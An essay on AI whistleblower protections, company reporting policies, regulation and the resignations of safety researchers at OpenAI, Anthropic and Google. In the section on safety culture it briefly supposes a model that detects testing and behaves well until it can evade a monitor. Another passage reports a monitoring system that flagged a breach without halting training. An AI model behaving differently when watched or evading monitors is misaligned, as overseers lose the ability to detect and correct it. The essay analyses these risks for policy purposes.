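Advocates can reply that a weak regulator could hardly make things worse because the companies already make these decisions themselves, but that holds only if state laws survive. The Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years, and the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. A captured federal regulator could then leave the public with less protection than California law provides now. Publishing the regulator's decisions would help, as would letting the public challenge approvals in court, to match the companies' right to challenge refusals.

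### Rules that stop at the border

Although US law can't make a Chinese laboratory respond to a warning, it can reach Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Reuters named as the US companies with models advanced enough for the Senate bill to cover. If an OpenAI researcher finds a dangerous fault in one of the company's models, the US can compel OpenAI to respond without China's agreement. The limited reach of US law is a stronger objection to a long halt in development, because a foreign developer might build the same thing in the meantime.

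Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants an international agreement. On November 30, 2026, he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
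- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These cover incident reports and outside checks, but do not mention approval before release or training. "Step in" could mean a power to halt a model, though Burnham's office has not specified who would hold that power. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

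The proposed international agreement faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Company opposition may not be uniform, since Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act in September. Britain plans to seek the agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks drag on, British staff with a warning to raise will be left waiting for both the agreement and the domestic law.

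## Two positions in between: protect disclosure by law, or change how the companies work

Defenders of company safeguards and advocates of binding rules disagree about who should decide what to do after a warning. Others care more about disclosure, and would leave technical decisions with the companies but stop them from keeping warnings secret. Still others care more about how the companies work, and doubt that hotlines or statutes can do much at a company that is always rushing towards its next launch.

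### A right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, yet have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. The companies also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, the signatories wrote, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the company, which may be failing to address them.

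In their view, ordinary whistleblower law does not solve this because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A hospital clerk who reports fraudulent bills can point to the law her employer is breaking, but in 2024 a researcher who thought her company was about to release a dangerous model after too little testing usually had no such law to cite. The problem is partly circular, because legislators need insiders to tell them which practices to ban, but the law mainly protects insiders after a ban exists.

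The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding pay or shares they have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
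4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

One reason for the first principle was that, until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with the loss of vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

Companies have most to fear from the fourth principle, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If Compliance reviewed the concern of the researcher whose colleague dropped twelve test runs from a summary, and concluded that the right people were making the decision, the company would say its process had worked. The researcher would disagree because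 nobody had gone back to the logs. A deadline for a reasoned answer would settle some of these disputes, though a company could meet it with a poor answer.

Despite its title, the letter asked companies to make promises rather than asking legislators to create a right. The signatories' principles can protect an employee against a hostile employer only if a court can enforce them.

### What California's experts proposed

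The experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 took up the legal question in their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. They did not endorse or oppose any particular bill. Their general approach was "trust but verify", under which companies keep developing and testing models while outsiders get enough information to check the companies' claims. They drew partly on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies' own research into the harm their products caused stayed largely out of public view for years.

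The experts considered extending legal protection beyond employees to others with inside knowledge, such as contractors. A contractor who red-teams a model may see the same failure as an employee, and a company can end a contract more easily than it can dismiss an employee. The experts also supported a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action, for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Without one, a company can suspend a researcher's account or threaten to sue.

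They shared the letter's objection to laws that protect only reports of illegal acts, and suggested that legislators might borrow good-faith reporting from fields such as cybersecurity. That standard would suit the case of the twelve missing runs. The researcher would need to show that she honestly and reasonably believed the summary hid a danger, and she would stay protected even if her colleague turned out to be right. It also partly answers the trade groups' complaint that "catastrophic risk" is too subjective, because a court could protect her without deciding which of the two understood the model better. The company would still have to spend time on reports that turned out to be honest mistakes.

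The experts proposed an incident reporting system that would require developers to report to government and let users report voluntarily. Officials would then share the reports with agencies that had the expertise and legal authority to address the harm. Expertise and authority are also useful criteria for judging possible recipients of a whistleblower's report. METR has the expertise to interpret the researcher's 200 test runs but no authority over the company. California's Attorney General has some authority but would need to hire people who can read the logs. The company's board can have both, but it also has the conflict of interest that led the researcher to look elsewhere.

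SB 53, which became law three months after the experts' report, reserves its special protection for a narrower group than the experts had considered.

### When a warning gets out and nobody can act on it

If all four principles were law and the researcher used them, the board, a regulator and an outside evaluator would each receive her account, and after some weeks the newspapers might too. But the principles would not require any of them to delay the release.

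Publicity can still matter, because customers, insurers and investors can respond to a test result once they know about it, and a chief executive may prefer a short delay to a week of bad press. The lawsuit and the new bills came within about four months of the news of the Hugging Face breach, which is fast for governments.

But the breach had already happened, and a victim could describe it. A warning concerns something that may never happen, and the company can usually find a qualified person who thinks it won't. A warning also has to work quickly. If the release is ten days away, a law passed a year later will come too late for that model and can only help with future ones.

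The letter's signatories presented disclosure by employees as a stopgap while government oversight was missing, and never claimed it could replace regulation. Protecting disclosure is a good way to find out which rules are needed, and it makes any regulator better informed. Without regulation, though, disclosure depends on embarrassing the company, which will probably work better if the company cares about its reputation for safety.

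### David Robinson's resignation

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company and counted himself among its longest-serving employees. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

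These reports tell the public what a new model does and what risks it may carry. Josh Marshall explains in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* that Robinson is not a programmer and that his team worked between the people building the models and everyone else. Marshall, who distrusts both AI's promoters and the people who predict disaster, thought Robinson had joined in 2023 with a similar outlook. After three years at the company, Robinson could no longer rule out the arguments about catastrophic risk. His job gave him an unusually good view of how OpenAI prepares for a launch, but his opinion on whether researchers can make a model safe probably deserves less weight than theirs.

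Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He called this trial and error, and granted that the company had thrived on it. But he wrote that the method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted from TechCrunch in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable.

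Trial and error is a good way to improve a product if each error does limited damage and someone notices it in time to learn from it. A chatbot that gives a silly answer meets both conditions. Robinson's examples, including the Hugging Face breach, involve systems that may not. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarised another example in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards after the breach, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and it took two and a half hours for someone to stop the training run by hand.

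He wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He blamed the company's pace instead, saying that it "sprints from one launch to the next", which leaves little time to think about larger changes. According to 新智元's summary, he also said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

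So he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have layers of backup and plan slowly enough that one person's mistake does not become a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was also tightening security in research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The reply has some substance. Constantin reported that in the week of the resignation OpenAI shelved the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson's essay cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who warns of a catastrophic loss of control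 in the very near future. Christiano had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, with a seat on the committee that gives final approval to safety decisions.

A company indifferent to safety would be unlikely to have shelved the model or appointed Christiano. But Robinson objected to the company's practice of finding dangers by running into them, and holding back a model after it fails a test is consistent with that practice. More monitoring helps with this problem only if an alarm leads promptly to a shutdown.

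### What Robinson wants from the law

According to 新智元, the essay proposes that AI companies borrow much more of the safety experience of aviation and nuclear power, and that they develop the science needed to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching before they build markedly more capable systems. Neither proposal mentions a licence or a regulator, and a company could act on both without a new law. Some readers still took the essay as a demand for legislation. One example is Engadget's headline for the report by Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*, although the summary beneath it mentions only redundancy and careful planning.

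The headline is closer to Robinson's wider view. In 新智元's paraphrase, he concluded that the push for safety can only come from outside the company. According to Talking Points Memo, his basic argument in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein a few days later was that government regulation is required, on a model similar to nuclear power or aviation. He seems to have seen the problem as one of culture and decided that the company could not fix it alone.

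### Would a culture of care survive?

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency began to use the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They meant the habits and attitudes that give safety the attention it warrants, ahead of other goals. Advocates of this approach rightly object that hotlines and statutes both depend on somebody noticing a problem and thinking it worth raising. If the researcher's manager had routinely asked what summaries left out, the twelve runs would have been back in the report the same afternoon, and the researcher would not have needed a lawyer.

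The nuclear comparison also shows when and why backups work. If each of three barriers fails once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million. If a single cause can defeat all three, the chance may be close to one in a hundred. A model that can detect when it is being tested or watched could be such a cause, because it might pass the tests before release and then behave well until it had a chance to evade the monitor. This makes Robinson's second proposal the harder and more important of the two. Nuclear engineers can teach an AI company to build a shutdown that does not wait for a human, but they have no experience with reactors that behave differently during inspections.

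Commercial pressure is the more familiar difficulty. When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic has made safety central to its identity, yet Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, wrote on leaving in February 2026 of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. People who leave are likely to be gloomier than those who stay, and Sharma did not give a specific reason for going. Even so, OpenAI's critics made much the same complaint more than two years apart, which makes it hard to attribute to one bad period.

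Slow planning, like a voluntary pause, is easier for a company with a comfortable lead than for one that has just fallen behind. A company's culture can also change without any announcement when new managers arrive or investors lose patience. A written safety framework at least lets outsiders compare what the company does with what it wrote.

Nuclear operators face commercial pressure too, but they need a licence to run a reactor, and in the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend that licence or order a plant to shut down. An operator that hurries risks losing all the plant's income, so even a manager who cares only about money has a reason to be careful. An AI company that copied the industry's backups and planning would still lack this incentive, because it needs no such licence.

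## Do the companies' reporting channels work?

No licence requires an AI company to look for its own mistakes, so a lot depends on whether staff can report them internally and get a useful answer. OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024, before any other frontier developer, and replaced the three-page original with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had been calling on the companies to publish their policies since July 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with acting without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. OpenAI had published its policy after the row over its non-disparagement agreements.

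A company can write a good policy that nobody uses, and most of the evidence so far concerns the writing.

### OpenAI's policy, step by step

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) covers employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. This includes contractors who red-team models, although OpenAI asks contractors to tell their own employer first unless the problem is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. The policy mentions former staff only in an appendix on the European Union. In its survey response for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI did not list former employees among the people it protects from retaliation.

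Almost any safety worry counts as an "AI Safety Concern" under OpenAI's policy. Examples include gaps in red-teaming, weak safeguards and failure to follow its Preparedness Framework. The reporter needs only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves more attention, so the policy protects people who are honestly mistaken. OpenAI investigates the same failure as misconduct only if someone broke the law or deliberately broke a company policy, so whether it investigates can depend on intent. The researcher whose colleague dropped twelve test runs from a summary cannot know whether the colleague did so deliberately, and an investigation would be the obvious way to find out.

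OpenAI's anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, has run since April 2024. In December 2025, Transformer criticised OpenAI's channels for running through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI's January policy revision put Compliance in charge instead. AIWI welcomed this change in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) but could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, human resources and the executives.

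Compliance can use the hotline to ask an anonymous reporter questions without learning who she is, and OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify her. If she gives her name, OpenAI shares it only with people who need to know. The promise to ask for her consent first appears only in the European appendix.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of alleged misconduct within two business days, in addition to the 30-day update, and it checks that the team taking the case has no conflict of interest. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its investigators can open a case against senior management, and bring in outside experts, without anyone's approval. That is a real strength, but the investigator still takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome.

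None of these deadlines appears in the part of the policy on safety concerns. For those concerns, OpenAI promises only that Compliance will tell the person who made the report when its review has ended. AIWI praised the new timelines without mentioning this omission, and the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for them. A researcher with a safety concern may have to rely on the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

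OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone who has spoken up, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. A fair employer needs an exception like this, because reporting a concern can't protect a person from every bad review, but a hostile manager would describe retaliation in the same words. OpenAI may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of case, such as those involving retaliation, discrimination, harassment or a hostile workplace. If the researcher loses a promotion eight months after raising a safety concern, she will have to complain again herself.

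AIWI found no way for OpenAI staff to appeal Compliance's answer to a safety concern, or to take a disagreement with it directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Staff can still go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI. But OpenAI (2026) forbids current and former staff from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, and gives national security as a reason.

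AIWI judged that the revision wholly or partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations it had made after studying the 2024 text, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told the group that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI's influence is hard to judge. The new text also leaves out several things that SB 53 requires, according to AIWI:

- monthly updates during an investigation
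- quarterly reports to officers and directors
- a yearly notice to staff of their rights
- a separate process for complaints about senior leaders

OpenAI may do all of this in practice, and the law applies whether or not the policy mentions it. Still, a researcher who has read only the policy won't know to ask for her monthly update. OpenAI seems to go further than SB 53 requires in one respect, because it lets all staff use the anonymous channel, while the law requires one only for covered employees.

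AIWI's most serious objection is that OpenAI's promises may not be enforceable. American technology companies usually employ people on terms that let either side end the job at any time, and an internal policy creates no legal right unless its wording does so. If OpenAI dismissed the researcher in breach of its policy, she might have a claim only if a statute also protected her report. AIWI therefore advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern internally. This is good advice for the individual, but if people use a channel only after seeing a lawyer, the company will hear about small problems late or not at all.

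### Anthropic's policy and its later revision

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected failures to comply with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company told the Future of Life Institute that a broader internal policy covers breaches of law and of other company rules, but it has not published that policy.

Under the December 2025 text, employees and board members could report, and it seemed to AIWI that research partners and the organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models could too. Anonymous reports went through NAVEX, an outside hotline service, to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer went to the company's president. So a complaint about how Anthropic had applied its safety framework would normally reach the person in charge of applying it, who would understand the complaint quickly but might also have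 made the decision in question.

Anthropic promised in the same text to check compliance with the policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called this the first public commitment of its kind from a frontier developer, but said it did not yet know what Anthropic would measure.

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. It told the institute that the new version adds reporting channels, matches version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and lets employees ask informally about a possible violation. The informal route could help a good deal, because the researcher with the twelve missing runs could ask whether omitting them breaks the rules before she accuses anyone, and a colleague who meant no harm would have a chance to correct the summary.

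Anthropic also told the institute that its policy explicitly covers misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public about what its models can do. OpenAI did not tick that option in the same survey, although its broad definition of a safety concern would probably let someone raise the issue anyway. OpenAI does better on deadlines. The institute gave Anthropic no points for acknowledging reports within a week, giving feedback within three months or offering an appeal.

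The narrow scope is also a problem because Anthropic can change what counts as a violation. The institute's summary asks the company to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. An employee who thinks the company should pause might have had a violation to report under the old text, but under the new text the same concern may count only as a disagreement.

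### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Google publishes a code of conduct that names several reporting channels, forbids retaliation and covers contractors as well as employees. It keeps its detailed whistleblowing policies internal. Meta gives its staff a full policy and publishes only a summary. It told the Future of Life Institute that it was working on a protocol for reports of catastrophic risk and of breaches of its AI safety framework. These reports would eventually go to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The recipients could presumably act on a warning, but at least one of them leads the work that the warning would delay.

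xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has published no policy. In the institute's 2025 survey, xAI answered that staff could report anonymously, but it specified no technical measures to protect their identity and set no deadlines. It has stated that employees can go to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". A researcher who has found a misleading test summary several months before a release would struggle to call the threat imminent.

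The institute found no public policy from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation, but it doesn't mention AI. The institute also says China has no regulatory framework for protecting AI whistleblowers, so staff there would have little other protection if a company's own channel failed.

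### Scores out of ten

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored eight companies' policies against 29 criteria. It took most of the criteria from the international standard on whistleblowing systems, the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines and the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and added some about AI. The criteria fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, checks on the system itself, and AI safety. The institute rated each company from 0 to 10 on each criterion, using public documents and the companies' answers to its survey. The overall score appears to be the unweighted average of the five group scores.

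These scores came before Anthropic published its policy and before OpenAI revised its own. A newer edition, from July 2026, covers both policies and uses evidence up to June 3.

| Company | Overall, November 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Investigations, July 2026 | Checks on the system itself, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6 | 0 |
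| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral (France) | not scored | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

The institute gave a 0 wherever it had no information, so DeepSeek's score doesn't show whether the company has a reporting channel.

The ranking of the top three means very little. Google told the institute that its policy had not changed since the previous year, yet its average rose by 0.7, more than twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in July. OpenAI's score for letting investigators communicate with an anonymous reporter fell from 10 in November to 0 in July, although its new policy clearly promises this. Another 10 would have raised its average to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI could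 not find one in the policy.

Some of these differences may come from the survey, because the institute relies on the companies' own answers for much of its information. Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the questions, which it apparently had not done in 2025. The survey also asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders such as regulators and journalists after internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection, but its added note mentioned only government agencies, and its policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for this, which seems generous outside Europe.

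The scores are more useful for showing what nearly all the policies lack. No company earned a point for monitoring retaliation for a year after an investigation ends, and only Google earned any for a formal appeal. Only Meta earned any for checks on the system itself, which include staff training, outside certification and measuring results, and it earned them for training.

Meta is also the best example of the gap between a policy and its practice. The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Meta had taken Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir critical of the company, to arbitration, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The memoir is not about a dangerous AI model, and an arbitrator sided with Meta at an early stage. Even so, a Meta researcher deciding whether to raise a concern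 has probably heard about the penalty and may never have read the whistleblowing policy.

### Do staff know and trust the channels?

AIWI argues in its campaign that many AI employees don't know about their company's reporting channels. The claim seems to come from interviews, which can show that the problem exists but not how common it is. If many employees are unaware of the channels, publishing a better policy will do little until companies also explain it to their staff.

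Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. This matters for OpenAI, which wants staff to raise most safety concerns in ordinary discussion. But "AI workers" could include many people who have never worked for a frontier developer. Someone who stays silent in a meeting might also write to the hotline afterwards, where they can be anonymous. The study is a reason to ask staff at the frontier developers about this directly, but it can't replace their answers.

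AIWI has set up a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can say whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they would use. AIWI promises a report but gives no sample size or results.

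The main difficulty is recruitment. To keep the survey anonymous, AIWI makes every question optional, including the name of the employer. It tries to exclude impostors by recruiting through routes it can verify, asking questions that only an insider could answer, and removing contradictory responses. These checks may keep outsiders out, but they cannot make the sample representative. People with a grievance have more reason to spend 15 minutes on the survey, and the most frightened employees may not open it. AIWI could reassure them more clearly, since it promises "no metadata collection" in one place but describes monitoring "metadata on survey completion" in another.

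AIWI does not plan to compare companies, so even a large response won't show whether staff trust Anthropic's channel more than Google's. Each company could ask its own staff. The Future of Life Institute proposes, as a mark of good practice, an anonymised staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It cites no such survey from any of the nine companies.

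People generally try internal channels first. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an AIWI campaign post, three-quarters of people who won US Securities and Exchange Commission awards for tips had first reported inside their organisation. If AI staff behave the same way, most warnings will reach the company before anyone else, and the company will know much more than the public about whether its channel works.

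### The missing figures

None of the nine companies appears to publish how many reports its staff make, what happens to those reports, or how many of the staff who make them complain of retaliation. The institute scored all nine companies 0 for measuring how well their systems perform. Anthropic came closest to publishing such figures when it informally gave METR some information about the use of its channel during a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI. AIWI believes Anthropic would be the first AI company to reach what AIWI calls "Level 2" transparency if it published such figures regularly.

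Some large companies already publish whistleblowing statistics every year, and the institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples. AI companies publish comparable numbers about their customers. Anthropic disclosed that users it had banned filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and that it overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. These figures give readers some idea of how often the company reverses its decisions, without revealing anything about a particular user.

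Without similar figures for staff reports, outsiders have to rely on the cases that become public, and these are a badly skewed sample. AIWI has collected six accounts from named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous ones from AI and other large technology companies. They are useful evidence of what speaking up can achieve and how it can harm the whistleblower. But when a manager listens and fixes the problem, the employee doesn't need to call a journalist or a support group. OpenAI's pause of its long-horizon model in July 2026 suggests that this sometimes happens, and the public knows about it only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

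Individual cases are also hard to judge. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, discuss a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product. OpenAI says it dismissed her for an unrelated reason, which she denies, and they point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation. One disputed dismissal proves little, but departure rates could show a pattern. If people who used the hotline left the company at three times the rate of their colleagues, managers would need to explain the difference.

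Some figures could be misleading, however. Suppose that 40 people at each of two companies see a serious problem in a year. At company A, 30 of them report it, and the company acts on 15 of the reports. At company B, only three report it, and the company acts on all three. Company B can say that it acts on 100% of reports, compared with 50% at company A, even though it has dealt with three problems and company A has dealt with 15. To see how many problems go unreported, the public would also need survey data on how often staff saw something wrong and kept quiet.

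A count of closed cases would have a similar weakness, because OpenAI could close the researcher's case without anyone rechecking the twelve runs. The figures would need to include how often someone outside the team re-examined the evidence, and how often a report changed or delayed a release.

Companies could fairly object that such numbers might expose people in a small team, where "one report, upheld" might identify both the reporter and the accused. A company with thousands of employees could still publish yearly totals in ranges, or let an outside body such as METR see the details and publish a summary.

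For now, nobody outside these companies can say whether the channels work. Neither low scores nor the lack of a recent scandal at a company is enough to tell. The case for voluntary safeguards depends first on the claim that staff who see a danger report it internally, and that claim remains untested. Testing it should take the largest developers little extra work, because SB 53 already requires them to compile reports for their directors every quarter.

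## What the resignations and dismissals of safety researchers show

Frontier developers publish no figures on the concerns their staff report, so outsiders learn how these companies treat warnings mostly from people who have left. Former staff can describe whom they told and what happened next, which is not in any policy document. But they give one side of a dispute, and companies rarely respond in detail.

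### Google, 2020 and 2021

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked for the reasons and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't give them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru maintains that the company fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of the company's standard for publication.

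Mitchell protested, and in February 2021 Google dismissed her as well. The company said she had taken confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of its systems. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly. Employees who want to prove mistreatment will probably need to keep documents, which may break company rules, so the employee's and the company's accounts of such a dismissal can both be accurate.

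Mitchell later told a US Senate hearing that when you blow the whistle, "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money". The San Francisco Public Press reported that she had been terrified she would never work in technology again. She did find a new job, at Hugging Face.

Gebru's paper came out a few months after she left, so anyone could read it and judge whether Google had been right to object. Outsiders can't judge a dispute about an unreleased model this way.

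### OpenAI's 2024 departures and its exit contracts

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. William Saunders, a team member, resigned in February 2024 because he was increasingly worried about how aggressively OpenAI was pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people's mental abilities.

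Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, followed in May. Besides his remark about "shiny products", he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and promised to do it. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

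Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He told The New York Times that he had urged Altman to put more effort into safety, and that Altman had agreed but little had changed.

Kokotajlo also made an allegation that was easy to check, which is rare in exit statements. He said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Microsoft at first denied this, then looked again and confirmed it.

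When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Saunders later told the Senate that anyone who refused could lose all their shares. The agreement also barred people from disclosing that they had signed it. So if a former employee said nothing about OpenAI in 2023, outsiders couldn't tell whether she had no complaints or had signed the agreement.

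Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested (already earned) shares. The company then told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from their non-disparagement terms unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them.

Within two weeks, seven former OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter, five of them under their own names. The timing suggests that the contracts had deterred some criticism, though the row may have encouraged them to sign. According to the San Francisco Public Press, SB 53 protects a whistleblower's salary and benefits but does not mention the clawback of shares. For protection against clawbacks, staff have to rely on other laws and on the company keeping its word.

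In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, for allegedly leaking information, in a case that resembles its later dismissals. Aschenbrenner said on a podcast that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders could not resolve the dispute, partly because they did not know which documents OpenAI normally let its staff share.

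### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

A count of "safety departures" would lump together people with quite different complaints. Steven Adler, who had led safety work at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He called the race towards AGI a very risky gamble, but did not accuse OpenAI of mishandling a particular warning. The disputed dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive came in January 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

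On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

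Few critics have done the same work at both companies, so the comparison deserves some weight. But pretraining researchers build a model's general abilities, so Coxon may have seen less of how either company tests a model or handles a warning. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions no complaint by Coxon to a manager, a hotline or the board. Neither company immediately commented.

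Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. To judge whether he was right, outsiders would need to know which corners Anthropic had cut.

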